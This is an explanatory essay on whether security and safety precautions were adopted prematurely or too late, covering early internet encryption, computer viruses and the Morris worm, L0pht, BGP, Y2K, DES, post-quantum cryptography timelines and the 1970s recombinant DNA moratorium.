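### Would early security have killed the network?

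Cerf has suggested that requiring encryption early might have hindered the internet's adoption. In eWeek's *Why Vint Cerf Thinks Net Security Should Go Back to the Future* (2014), he warned more generally that shutting the network down to prevent abuse would destroy "the golden goose", because so many businesses began without asking anyone's permission. Diffie, who spent his career promoting encryption, thinks it was "incredibly lucky" that a secure network was impossible in the 1970s. He argues that a network able to keep people out would have kept out startups.

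There is a strong argument against building in some kinds of security from the start. *Designs for an Internet* (Clark, 2016) explains that the internet provides only a best effort to deliver each packet, a standard so vague that almost any technology can meet it. Requiring every computer to have approved hardware and centrally issued keys would have made joining much harder. The military network is some evidence of this, since it had security and did not become the internet, though its owners never wanted it to.

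But Diffie's argument is about controlling who gets in, and encryption can work without doing that. Most web traffic is now encrypted, and anyone can still start a website. The designers could also have made security optional and left room for it in the protocols. Cerf said in 2014 that he would "absolutely have used" modern encryption if it had been available to him, according to Slashdot's *TCP/IP Might Have Been Secure From the Start If Not For the NSA*.

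The retrofit that Cerf expected happened on the web. Netscape added encryption to its browser in the mid-1990s, and a browser and a website could use it without waiting for anyone else. But by early 2017, only about half of the pages that Firefox users loaded were encrypted. The claim that security could wait was partly right, because compulsory encryption was premature in the 1970s. However, the designers underestimated how long adding it would take, and they could have left more room for it with little effort.

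### Viruses and the Morris worm

Cohen's 1987 proposal to the National Science Foundation followed several years of experiments with computer viruses. A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs, so anyone who runs an infected program spreads it further. In *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) reports that he thought of the first test on 3 November 1983, wrote the virus in eight hours, and demonstrated it to a security seminar a week later.

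Cohen hid the virus in a new program that drew diagrams of a computer's files, and announced the program on the system's bulletin board. When other people ran it, the virus gained their access rights, and eventually those of an administrator. Cohen controlled each infection by hand and did no damage. Even people who knew about the attack were infected, and in all five trials he got full control of the system within an hour.

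| Test | Time to write the virus | Time to full control |
|---|---|---|
| Unix computer, 1983 | 8 hours | under 5 minutes to under an hour, average under 30 minutes |
| Univac with military-style security, 1984 | 18 hours | not measured |
| Estimate from users' sharing habits, 1984 | none written | 30 seconds to 48 hours, average 30 minutes |

The Univac's security rules prevented secret information from flowing down to people without clearance but let programs move up, so a virus could spread from an ordinary user to a more secret level without breaking any rule. Cohen had avoided exploiting software bugs to show that fixing them would not be enough to stop viruses.

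After the first tests, the administrators banned further security experiments on their system, including a plan to record traces that could help track viruses. Cohen also negotiated for months to test other systems, but the security officer refused to read the proposals. When administrators finally let him measure how users shared programs, he found that a few users did most of the sharing. Simple changes, such as giving administrators a separate account for everyday work, could slow an attack by several orders of magnitude. The bans were wrong because the work required few resources and had already started to produce useful defences.

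The 1987 refusal is harder to judge. Viruses were already spreading among personal computers, and Lemos reports that researchers had identified about 200 by the end of 1990 and over 70,000 by 2003. But in 1987 companies were starting to sell antivirus software, so some of the research would have happened anyway.

The Morris worm is weaker evidence against the agency than it first appears, because Cohen's research was about attacks that needed no bugs and probably would not have stopped it. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released the worm on 2 November 1988. Unlike a virus, a worm spreads by itself. His got in by guessing passwords, abusing trust between computers and exploiting bugs, including a buffer overflow, in which a program accepts more data than it has room for and runs part of it as instructions. A US Air Force study had described this flaw in 1972.

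Morris does not seem to have intended any damage. The worm checked whether a computer was already infected, but one time in seven it made another copy anyway, and the copies overloaded the machines. Lemos says it infected about 5 per cent of the computers on the internet. The more common figure is 6,000 out of 60,000, or 10 per cent, but this was a guess. Estimates of the cost ranged from $100,000 to $10 million.

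Programmers at Berkeley and MIT worked out defences against the 1988 worm within about a day, but they had trouble sharing them because many sites had cut off their own email by disconnecting from the network. Within weeks the Defense Department paid for an emergency centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate future responses. A list of telephone numbers would have helped, and people could have prepared one without predicting this particular worm. The claim that such preparation could wait was wrong. The score for the research grant remains unresolved.

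### The L0pht testimony

By the 1990s software companies had a commercial reason to leave security until later. In a May 1995 memo, Bill Gates told Microsoft's executives to "go overboard on Internet features", though he also said that plans for security needed strengthening. Timberg (2015) quotes a former Microsoft manager who recalled that employees whose features missed the deadline didn't get stock.

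In May 1998 seven members of L0pht, a group of hackers from Boston, told a US Senate committee that software, hardware and networks were all unsafe. They said companies had no reason to care, because failures cost them nothing. They also said any one of the seven could take down the internet in 30 minutes. The committee's chairman, Fred Thompson, replied, "We're going to have to do something about it," but Congress did little.

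One of L0pht's discoveries shows how compatibility preserves a weakness. Windows accepted passwords of up to 14 characters but also stored them in an older form, split into two halves of seven. There are 26¹⁴, or about 65 billion billion, possible 14-letter passwords, but an attacker who can guess each half separately needs at most 2 × 26⁷, or about 16 billion, guesses, four billion times fewer. Microsoft kept the old form so that Windows could work with older systems, and did not turn it off by default until Windows Vista, about nine years after L0pht publicly mocked it.

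In May 2000 the ILOVEYOU worm spread through Microsoft's email program and infected an estimated 10 per cent of the world's computers. After more worms and complaints from large customers, Gates made security the company's highest priority in January 2002, and Microsoft took thousands of engineers off product development to overhaul how it built software. Timberg says the results took years to appear, and old flaws remained on computers that people had not upgraded. Attackers also moved on to other companies' products.

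The companies' decision to leave security for later was wrong for society, although it made commercial sense for Microsoft, which grew enormously in those years. L0pht was right about the software and the incentives. Nobody has tested its claim that it could take down the internet in 30 minutes, and no one has taken down the whole internet since.

### Routing as a slow retrofit

The 30-minute claim relied on weaknesses in the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which engineers sketched over lunch in 1989 as a quick fix for a growing network. Each of the internet's more than 70,000 separately run networks uses BGP to announce to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and the original protocol has no way to check whether these announcements are true. In 1997 a faulty router at a small American provider drew in traffic meant for much of the internet. In February 2008 Pakistan Telecom tried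 to block YouTube inside Pakistan and accidentally made it unreachable in much of the world for about two hours.

Stephen Kent and colleagues at the engineering firm BBN published a secure version of BGP in 2000, but it required a lot of extra computing, and operators did not adopt it. In a simpler system that began in 2011, the owner of a block of addresses publishes a signed record naming the network that may announce the block, and other networks can reject announcements that don't match the record.

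In May 2024, records covered half of the routes using the older type of internet address, according to a monitor run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2025 the share was still between 50 and 60 per cent, 14 years after the system began and 27 years after L0pht's testimony.

A record protects a route only if other networks check it. If 55 per cent of routes have records and a quarter of networks check them, only about 14 per cent of the combinations of route and network are protected (0.55 × 0.25). Protection is better in practice because many of the largest carriers check. Doug Madory of Kentik, a network-monitoring company, found that this checking cuts the spread of a bad announcement by between a half and two-thirds. But the records don't stop an attacker from pretending to be a step on the way to the rightful network.

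Routing security has spread slowly because a network that pays to check routes mostly protects other networks' addresses, while the safety of its own addresses depends on what other networks do. The belief that engineers could easily add security later was wrong, though the damage so far has been much smaller than the hacker group L0pht feared.

### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers stored years as two digits to save expensive memory, so many programs would read "00" as 1900. Bob Bemer, a computer scientist who had worked at IBM, warned about this in print in 1971 and 1979. Few people acted, mainly because managers expected to replace their programs long before 2000. Like the ARPANET's engineers, they were wrong about how long their systems would last. The problem got wide attention only after Peter de Jager, a Canadian consultant, published the article "Doomsday 2000" in 1993.

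Unlike most retrofits, the Y2K repair had a fixed deadline. Each organisation would also suffer from its own failures, and could test its systems by setting the clock forward. Even so, the work was difficult. The National Research Council's *Technology Risk as a Socially Embedded Issue* (2007) describes how the US Air Force tried to divide the work into separate parts and largely failed. No single unit was responsible for the whole problem, and the hardest part was that units depended on one another's systems.

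The research firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost of fixing the Year 2000 problem at $300 billion to $600 billion. The US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion. Many programmers used a cheap fix called windowing, which reads low two-digit years, such as 00 to 19, as 2000 to 2019. This only postponed the problem for programs that stayed in use.

Some systems failed anyway. The US military lost the use of some spy satellite data for several days. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated mothers' ages and gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. But there was no disaster, and countries such as Italy, Russia and South Korea, which had spent much less, seemed to do about as well as the United States.

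The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending had been unnecessary. He pointed out that many small businesses and schools had done little and had few problems, so it would often have been cheaper to fix systems when they failed. Defenders of the spending reply that countries that started later depended less on old computers, could learn from others, and used software that American companies had already repaired. Both arguments have some force. We can learn little about a bank with millions of lines of old code from a small shop with a few standard programs, but the shop's experience does suggest that shops didn't need the same precautions as banks.

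The year 2000 bug was a real danger. In the mid-1990s, tills at a Michigan grocery store crashed repeatedly when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. It is still unclear how much damage the repairs prevented.

The claim that the problem could wait was partly right. Leaving old programs alone until the 1990s saved work because companies replaced many of them, and the repairs were finished in time. But programmers kept writing new code with two-digit years through the 1980s and into the 1990s, when memory had become much cheaper. Using four digits in new programs would have cost little and left far less to repair.

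## Waiting until an attack on encryption becomes practical

The programmers who repaired the year 2000 bug knew exactly when their deadline was, but people who protect secret messages rarely know when someone will be able to break the encryption. Many of them prefer to wait until an attack looks practical. Adding protection to a system already in use is often slow and expensive, and it cannot protect messages that an attacker has already copied.

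### Mosca's inequality

In the 2010s the Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a simple test for when to start replacing an encryption method. It uses three lengths of time:

- X is how many years the data must stay secret.
- Y is how many years the replacement will take.
- Z is how many years remain until an attack works.

If X + Y > Z, work must start now, however distant the attack seems.

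People keep sending data under the old encryption method until its replacement is complete, Y years from now, and the data must stay secret for X years after it is sent. If an attack becomes practical Z years from now, any data that must stay secret beyond that point is exposed. This includes everything sent under the old method between year Z − X and year Y.

Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program, are a little different because a forger needs a working attack while people still accept the old signatures. X is therefore usually zero, and the only danger is then that Y is longer than Z.

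The inequality shows when waiting will leave data exposed, but not whether protecting the data is worth the cost. Using it also requires a value for Z, which is what people usually disagree about.

### The 56-bit standard

In 1975 the US National Bureau of Standards proposed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which IBM had designed, for unclassified government data. Banks later used it widely. A DES key has 56 binary digits, so there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 million billion, possible keys. An attacker who has part of a message in both plain and encrypted form can try keys until one fits. The bureau's equipment would have needed about 17,000 years, but a million devices working in parallel would need a millionth of the time.

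Diffie and Hellman thought the Data Encryption Standard's key was too short. In 1977 they estimated that a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try every key in about 20 hours.

The bureau had already held two workshops to examine such criticism. At the first, in August 1976, engineers from industry and government designed key-search machines on paper. They concluded that a machine able to find a key in about a day would cost several tens of millions of dollars and could not be running before 1990 (Meissner, 1976, *Report of the Workshop on Estimation of Significant Advances in Computer Technology*).

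Hellman spoke at the second workshop, in September. *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977) records that participants heard the $20 million estimate and another of at least $72 million. One person thought the machine would cost $200 million and never be built. Others said the cost would fall tenfold every five years. The workshop concluded that a 56-bit key was "adequate at present for business applications" and that the bureau should adopt the standard, while work continued on a replacement.

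In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used a machine that cost about $220,000 to find a DES key in 56 hours. Trying every key would have taken it about nine days. The official date of 1990 was therefore defensible, since the first publicly known machine came eight years later, though an intelligence agency may have had one earlier. The critics' forecast of falling costs was less accurate. If the price had dropped tenfold every five years from $20 million, the machine would have cost about $1,000 by 1998.

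The workshop's conclusion still left some of the data at risk. Suppose that in 1985 a hospital encrypted a file that had to stay secret for ten years. By the official estimate, an attack would be possible in five years, so the file was already unsafe when the hospital encrypted it.

The same is true with the date of the EFF machine, which makes Z 13 years. The bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), started looking for a replacement in 1997 and withdrew DES in 2005, so Y was about eight years. X + Y is then 18, five more than Z. Even if the replacement had started in 1985, ten-year secrets sent between 1988 and 1993 would have been exposed. Because it started in 1997, the exposed period ran from 1988 until users stopped using DES, which for some was 2005 or later.

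A 56-bit key was adequate in 1976 for a bank transfer, which may need to stay secret for only a few days. But Branstad and colleagues report that most participants also thought the key was good enough for companies' proprietary data, and a company may want to keep a chemical formula secret for decades. The participants had a reasonable estimate of when the attack would become practical, but they didn't compare it with how long the secrets had to last.

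Before DES was adopted, its designers could have strengthened it at little expense by lengthening the key, because each extra digit doubles the attacker's work. DES keys were 64 digits long, but eight of those digits served only to detect errors. If the design had used all 64 for secrecy, the EFF machine would have needed more than six years.

The workshop's answer for more sensitive data was to encrypt it twice with different keys. Diffie and Hellman showed that this helps much less than it seems to. An attacker who has a message and its encrypted version can encrypt the message with every possible first key, decrypt the encrypted version with every possible second key, and look for a result that appears in both sets. That takes about 2⁵⁷ steps instead of 2¹¹², though it also needs enormous storage. Encrypting three times works much better, and many banks eventually did so.

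The claim that a longer key could wait was right for payments but wrong for long-lived secrets. How much harm it did is unknown. Storage was expensive in the 1980s, and there is no public evidence that anyone recorded DES messages then and read them after 1998.

### What a quantum computer could break

Most encrypted data today uses the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which replaced DES and has keys of at least 128 bits. Before two computers can use AES, they must agree on a key, which they do using public-key methods such as RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography. RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different mathematical problem, but in 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both quickly.

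Shor's method for factoring a number N looks for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, choose a smaller number, such as 2, and divide its successive powers by 15. The remainders are 2, 4, 8, 1, 2, 4, 8, 1 and so on, repeating every four steps. If the pattern repeats every r steps and the chosen number is a, then

(a^(r/2) − 1) × (a^(r/2) + 1)

is a multiple of N, and each bracket usually shares a factor with N. Here r is 4, so the brackets are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. For a number of 2,048 binary digits, the size in common use for RSA, an ordinary computer would take far too long to find r. A quantum computer could find it by working on many powers at once and making the wrong answers cancel out.

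AES is much safer from quantum attack than public-key methods. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, explain that the best quantum attack on a 128-bit key needs about 2⁶⁴ steps, mostly one after another, so adding more machines helps little. People therefore need to replace their public-key methods, which is a big job, but can keep the rest of their encryption.

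### The falling estimates

Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, are so error-prone that engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. The number of physical qubits an attack needs therefore depends on the mathematics of the attack, the method of error correction and the quality of the hardware.

In 2012 researchers estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, lowered this to 20 million. In May 2025 Gidney, of Google, lowered it again to under a million. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* attributes the latest drop to approximate arithmetic, which needs fewer logical qubits, and to a denser way of storing idle qubits. The estimate fell a thousandfold in 13 years, although researchers did not assume better qubits.

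Several lower estimates followed in 2026. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, calculated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit elliptic curve in minutes. They kept the details of the attack secret and published a mathematical proof that they had it, but in June other researchers published a method that needs similar resources.

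In October 2026, Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues estimated in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* that 22,593 "cat qubits" could break RSA in just over three days. Qubits are prone to two kinds of error, and cat qubits nearly eliminate one of them, so error correction takes fewer qubits. The estimate assumes that each cat qubit goes about a hundred years without an error of the nearly eliminated kind, far longer than anyone has measured. If it goes only about an hour, the attack needs roughly 45,000 cat qubits. Most of the authors work at Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits.

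| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| 2012 | RSA | 1 billion | not given | similar to the next two rows |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA | 20 million | 8 hours | flat grid, 1 error in 1,000 operations |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA | under 1 million | under a week | same |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | elliptic curve | under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | same |
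| "Pinnacle" design, 2026 | RSA | under 100,000 | nearly a month | each qubit linked to ten others |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026 | RSA | 22,593 | 3.14 days | cat qubits |

The last two rows assume hardware that nobody has yet shown to work, so the table exaggerates how fast the requirement is falling. Existing machines have a few hundred to a few thousand physical qubits. *Quantum computing and blockchains*, published by a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that invests in cryptocurrencies, argues that public progress does not support predictions of a code-breaking machine before 2030.

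### Deadlines set before the danger

In August 2024, NIST published its first three standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. In March 2026, Google announced in *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear* that it would finish moving to post-quantum cryptography by 2029. The EFF called that date ahead of schedule but "not altogether unexpected".

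The White House followed in June with an executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), which warns that adversaries may be collecting American data now to decrypt it later. The most important federal systems must use post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The Hacker News (2026) notes that the earlier government-wide target was 2035. The European Union wants its members to begin the transition by the end of 2026, finish it for high-risk uses by 2030, and complete as much of the rest as feasible by 2035.

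The table applies Mosca's inequality to someone who starts switching to new encryption in 2026. It gives the earliest year in which a code-breaking machine could appear without exposing anything sent during the switch.

| Use | Years of secrecy | Move ends in 2029 | Move ends in 2035 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Signature on a login | 0 | 2029 | 2035 |
| Shopping order | 1 | 2030 | 2036 |
| Business plan | 10 | 2039 | 2045 |
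| Patient record | 30 | 2059 | 2065 |

Whether a machine that can break current encryption will exist by 2030 matters a great deal for signatures but very little for patient records. A hospital certain that the machine is 25 years away could still have a reason to change its key exchange now, because an attacker could record encrypted patient data today and decrypt it once the machine exists.

Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoins are vulnerable to quantum attack and dormant, in many cases because their owners have lost the keys. Owners without keys cannot transfer their coins to safer addresses, so for those coins Y, the migration time, is effectively infinite.

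### Gutmann's case against the effort

Peter Gutmann, a computer security researcher at the University of Auckland, thinks most of this work is a waste. *Why Quantum Cryptanalysis is Bollocks*, the slides for one of his talks, reviews the record of numbers factored with Shor's method. Physicists factored 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012, and failed with 35 in 2019. Both successes used shortcuts that depended on knowing the answer. Larger "records" used specially chosen numbers, including some of 2,048 digits whose two factors differed by only 2 or 6, which anyone could find by taking a square root. By Gutmann's count, nobody has used a quantum computer to find two factors that were really unknown.

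Gutmann also doubts that stored data is in much danger, because each web connection uses a fresh key, there are about 7 trillion connections a year, and few of them will interest anyone in 30 years. This argument holds for mass surveillance. At 18 minutes a key, the machine that Babbush and colleagues describe could break about 29,000 keys a year, or one for every 240 million connections. But a spy who has recorded an embassy's messages needs only the keys to those messages. Gutmann adds that most connections now use elliptic curves or similar methods instead of RSA. That is a reason for more concern, since elliptic curves appear to be quicker to break according to the 2026 estimates.

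His better argument is that security staff have more useful things to do. Nearly all real attacks exploit ordinary mistakes, such as bad website code, and each new encryption method adds complicated code with mistakes of its own. Some of his opponents accept this. *Bollocks* (2025), a reply by the quantum networking researcher Rodney Van Meter, agrees that companies have much larger security problems but disputes that the lack of factoring records shows a lack of progress.

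The objection is weaker for key exchange than for signatures. Żarski and colleagues find that organisations can change key exchange now at little cost. OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, already uses a post-quantum method by default, so many people made the change just by installing an update. Signatures are harder to change because the main new kind takes up about 2,400 bytes, compared with 64 for an elliptic-curve signature, and many systems have no room for it. A small firm with unpatched servers should probably patch them before spending anything on new signatures.

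### Valsorda's case for urgency

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the Go programming language, used to think there was time to redesign systems around the larger signatures. The estimates of early 2026 changed his mind. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (2026), he argues for installing the existing signatures immediately, even though they are awkward, and finishing by 2029.

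Valsorda admits that he doesn't understand all the physics, and he relies on experts who do. He argues that, to justify waiting, the people in charge of encryption would need to be sure that no code-breaking machine will exist in 2030. He doesn't see how a non-expert could put the chance of one below 1 per cent when specialists are issuing warnings.

People can doubt quantum computers and still hold this view. Hallam-Baker (2024), replying to Gutmann on a cryptography mailing list, expected people who bet on quantum computers to lose their money, but still put the chance of success at 1 per cent or more. In the same discussion, Farrell (2024) mostly agreed with Gutmann, but thought the possible harm was great enough to justify protecting key exchange, while wishing people would relax about signatures.

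A 1 per cent chance of disaster can justify a software update, but not necessarily replacing every signature in the world in three years. Valsorda says little about what that would cost or what other security work it would displace. Valsorda's argument is more persuasive for key exchange, where the cost is low and the damage to recorded data is permanent.

### Whether small demonstrations are a useful warning

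Gutmann says he would start to worry when quantum factoring records climbed steadily, as ordinary computers' records did from the 1990s. Valsorda thinks this is the wrong test and quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who compares it to asking the Manhattan Project in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion.

The comparison rests on how error correction works. For a common design, the error rate of a logical qubit is roughly proportional to

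(p / p₀)^((d + 1)/2),

where p is the error rate of the physical qubits, p₀ is a threshold of about 1 per cent and d is the size of the code, which grows as engineers add qubits. If p is 2 per cent, adding qubits makes the errors worse. If p is 0.1 per cent, each increase of 2 in d makes errors ten times rarer.

Pappalardo and colleagues say that a machine without error correction can perform thousands of operations, whereas breaking RSA takes billions. The largest number factored could therefore stay tiny for decades while engineers improve the components, and then grow very quickly. Gidney's figures support this. Factoring a 1,024-bit number takes 742 logical qubits and factoring a 2,048-bit number takes 1,399, so doubling the number's length requires only about twice as many logical qubits.

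Babbush and colleagues conclude that a public demonstration on even a 32-digit elliptic curve might mean that the move to new methods had already failed. They also expect the most advanced work to become secret. Such secrecy is plausible, but it makes their warning harder to test, because a lack of public results would then be little evidence for or against it.

Bernstein (2025), a cryptographer, objects that Gutmann's reasoning, applied 70 years ago, would have ruled out the Moon landing. Gutmann compares large quantum computers to faster-than-light travel, which nobody has demonstrated either. Neither analogy settles much. Large quantum computers are more like the Moon landing in that physicists know of no law that forbids them, but engineers have not yet shown that error correction keeps working at the scale an attack needs.

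Valsorda's side has the better argument on the narrow question of whether to wait for factoring records. Replacing encryption takes years, and those records would be a good trigger only if it took a few months. Better signs to watch are whether logical errors keep falling as engineers add qubits, how many logical qubits work together, and how many operations they complete before failing.

### The cost of moving too early

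In *Quantum Computing and Cryptography* (Schneier on Security, 2018), the security writer Bruce Schneier expected large quantum computers to take decades and said of the search for new encryption methods, "Luckily, we have time." He had good reason not to hurry, because new ones often fail.

- Rainbow, a signature method that reached the final round of NIST's competition, fell in 2022 to an attack that took a weekend on a laptop.
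- SIKE, a key-exchange method, fell the same year to an attack that took about an hour on an ordinary computer.
- HAWK, another signature method, had survived two rounds of review when its designers withdrew it in July 2026. Anthropic reported that month that one of its AI models, working with a researcher, had found an attack that roughly halved the strength of its keys.

Anyone who had relied on SIKE alone to guard against a possible future attack would have been exposed in 2022 to one that took little computing power. Gutmann notes that nearly half of the methods entered in NIST's competition have been broken, and takes this as a reason to distrust the rest. But the competition was meant to expose weak methods, and the three standards NIST published in 2024 were still unbroken in late 2026, though they have been tested much less than RSA.

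A hybrid, which combines an old method with a new one so that an attacker must break both, removes most of this risk. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a quantum computer breaks the old method while the data still matters, and a 5 per cent chance that someone breaks the new one. If the two are independent, the chance of losing the data with the hybrid is 1 per cent. Google used a hybrid when it tried SIKE in its Chrome browser in 2019, so the later break of SIKE did not expose the users' data.

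Valsorda supports hybrids for key exchange but now opposes them for most signatures, because agreeing on how to combine two signatures would take time. Relying on the new methods alone is a real risk, and it makes sense only for someone who thinks a quantum computer capable of the attack may arrive within a few years.

Research needed to start earlier than installation. NIST asked for proposals in 2016 and took eight years to reach its first standards. If it had waited for the 2026 estimates, the same process would have ended in 2034, five years after Google's target. The early start also gave researchers time to break SIKE and Rainbow before many systems depended on them.

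### What would settle the quantum case

Pappalardo and colleagues propose a test that would answer Gutmann's main objection. They would run all of Shor's method, with error correction and without knowing the answer in advance, on a 512-digit version of the problem behind an older kind of key exchange. Ordinary computers can already solve this problem, so the result would be easy to check. Unlike factoring 15, the test would use every component of an attack on RSA. It would need about 6,700 cat qubits.

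Success would show that the danger is real. But a full attack on RSA would need only about 3.4 times as many cat qubits, so anyone who waited for this result before starting to switch encryption would probably be too late. It would be convincing evidence against the danger if logical errors stopped falling beyond a certain size on any hardware, because of some effect that engineers cannot remove.

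If neither happens, the question will take a long time to settle. If no code-breaking machine exists by about 2065, even messages sent as late as 2035 that had to stay secret for 30 years will have been safe, and waiting will have done no harm in that respect. For now, the claim that it is too early to replace public-key encryption is unresolved.

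## Fear of stifling research in genetic engineering

Switching to new encryption too early mostly takes money and engineers' time. Limits on research can also prevent discoveries, and nobody can count how many. People who call such limits premature often argue that rules based on speculation will do more harm than the danger itself.

The best example for people who argue that a technology's risks were addressed too early is recombinant DNA, made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop some of this work in case it created new diseases. By 1978 their chairman, Paul Berg, had drafted a letter saying that experience since then had "strikingly altered our assessment" of the risks, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

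### A halted experiment and a voluntary pause

Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. One planned experiment would have put SV40 genes into *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In June 1971 Berg's student Janet Mertz described the plan at a summer course. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes among people.

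The danger was hypothetical. SV40 had already contaminated some polio vaccine, and available data on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates. Berg was annoyed at first, but he consulted colleagues and postponed the experiment that autumn. Mertz had her own doubts, which *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces less to cancer than to worries about where genetic engineering might lead. In 1972 Berg's group joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube, making the first recombinant molecule, but did not put it into *E. coli*.

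Berg's method was slow and difficult. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, developed a much easier one, using an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends on the DNA it cuts. When Boyer described their work that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting, someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA."

Donald Fredrickson later ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. According to his *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), two participants asked for a discussion of the hazards, and the next morning the conference voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. A smaller majority voted to publish the letter. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, who drafted it, warned that scientists might create hybrids "with biological activity of unpredictable nature" and asked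 for a committee to study the problem.

The Academy put Berg in charge. Researchers were already calling him for materials, and he recalled that some described a "horror experiment" they had hardly thought about. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop giving bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and to stop linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA.

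The moratorium was voluntary, and as far as anyone knows every laboratory observed it. Berg's group asked for the pause to last only until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them, and called for an international conference early the next year to discuss both.

### The objections at Asilomar

About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, from 24 to 27 February 1975. By then Watson wanted the moratorium to end without the detailed restrictions that one working group had proposed. He complained that nobody could measure the risks, and later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response".

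Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, worried about the recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". A law based on guesses could stay in force long after scientists had better information. Stanley Cohen refused to support a statement without seeing its final wording, and later said that people who disagreed had been afraid to say so. Lederberg's objection was the strongest, because a rigid law could do harm even if the danger was real.

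Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, asked the doubters whether anyone believed the work carried "absolutely no hazard". Nobody could claim that about this work or most other research. Berg recalled that lawyers "put the fear of God" into the audience on the last evening by explaining that scientists might be liable if an experiment hurt someone.

The next day the conference approved the organisers' statement, with only four or five people voting against it, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. The vote is weak evidence of what participants thought about the biological danger, because many also feared lawsuits and government control.

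### How containment worked

The organisers' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) allowed most research to resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk.

| Risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | lab coats, no eating or drinking, prompt disinfection |
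| Low | joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes | no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes mist |
| Moderate | putting DNA from mammals or animal viruses into bacteria | gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, weakened bacteria |
| High | work that could create a severe hazard | air locks, showers, treated waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

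The organisers also asked scientists to defer a few experiments. These involved DNA from highly dangerous germs, genes for toxins, or more than ten litres of bacteria that could make harmful products.

Physical containment uses barriers such as cabinets and air locks. Biological containment, which Brenner promoted at the conference, relies on bacteria that cannot survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama developed a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients it was unlikely to find in a sewer or a person's gut. Scientists also weakened the small rings of DNA and the viruses that carried new genes into the bacteria, to make the genes less likely to move to other hosts.

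NIH's standard for these weakened systems was that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million should keep the new DNA alive outside laboratory conditions. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so a spill of that size would leave about

1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000,000 = 10 survivors.

A ten-litre spill would leave about 100,000 survivors, which helps explain why the organisers treated large volumes separately. Physical barriers make a spill less likely and biological barriers reduce the number of survivors, so using both protects much better than using either alone.

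The weakened bacteria were better able to survive than their designers thought. The Harvard geneticist George Church and colleagues later found that the bacteria could live on nutrients from ordinary *E. coli* that had broken open. If the danger had been real, biological containment would have given less protection than the calculation suggests.

### Why opinion shifted

An NIH committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the day after the conference ended. In June 1976 NIH issued detailed guidelines, some of which were stricter than the conference's recommendations. Laboratories had to follow the guidelines to keep their funding.

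By then the public had joined the debate. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month moratorium while a review board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, studied the issue. After hearing over 100 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting the work continue, and the city wrote the NIH guidelines into local law. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

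Regulators restricted some of the experiments that could show whether the restrictions were necessary. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, describes a two-step answer to this problem, in which scientists first pause and then study the danger under containment.

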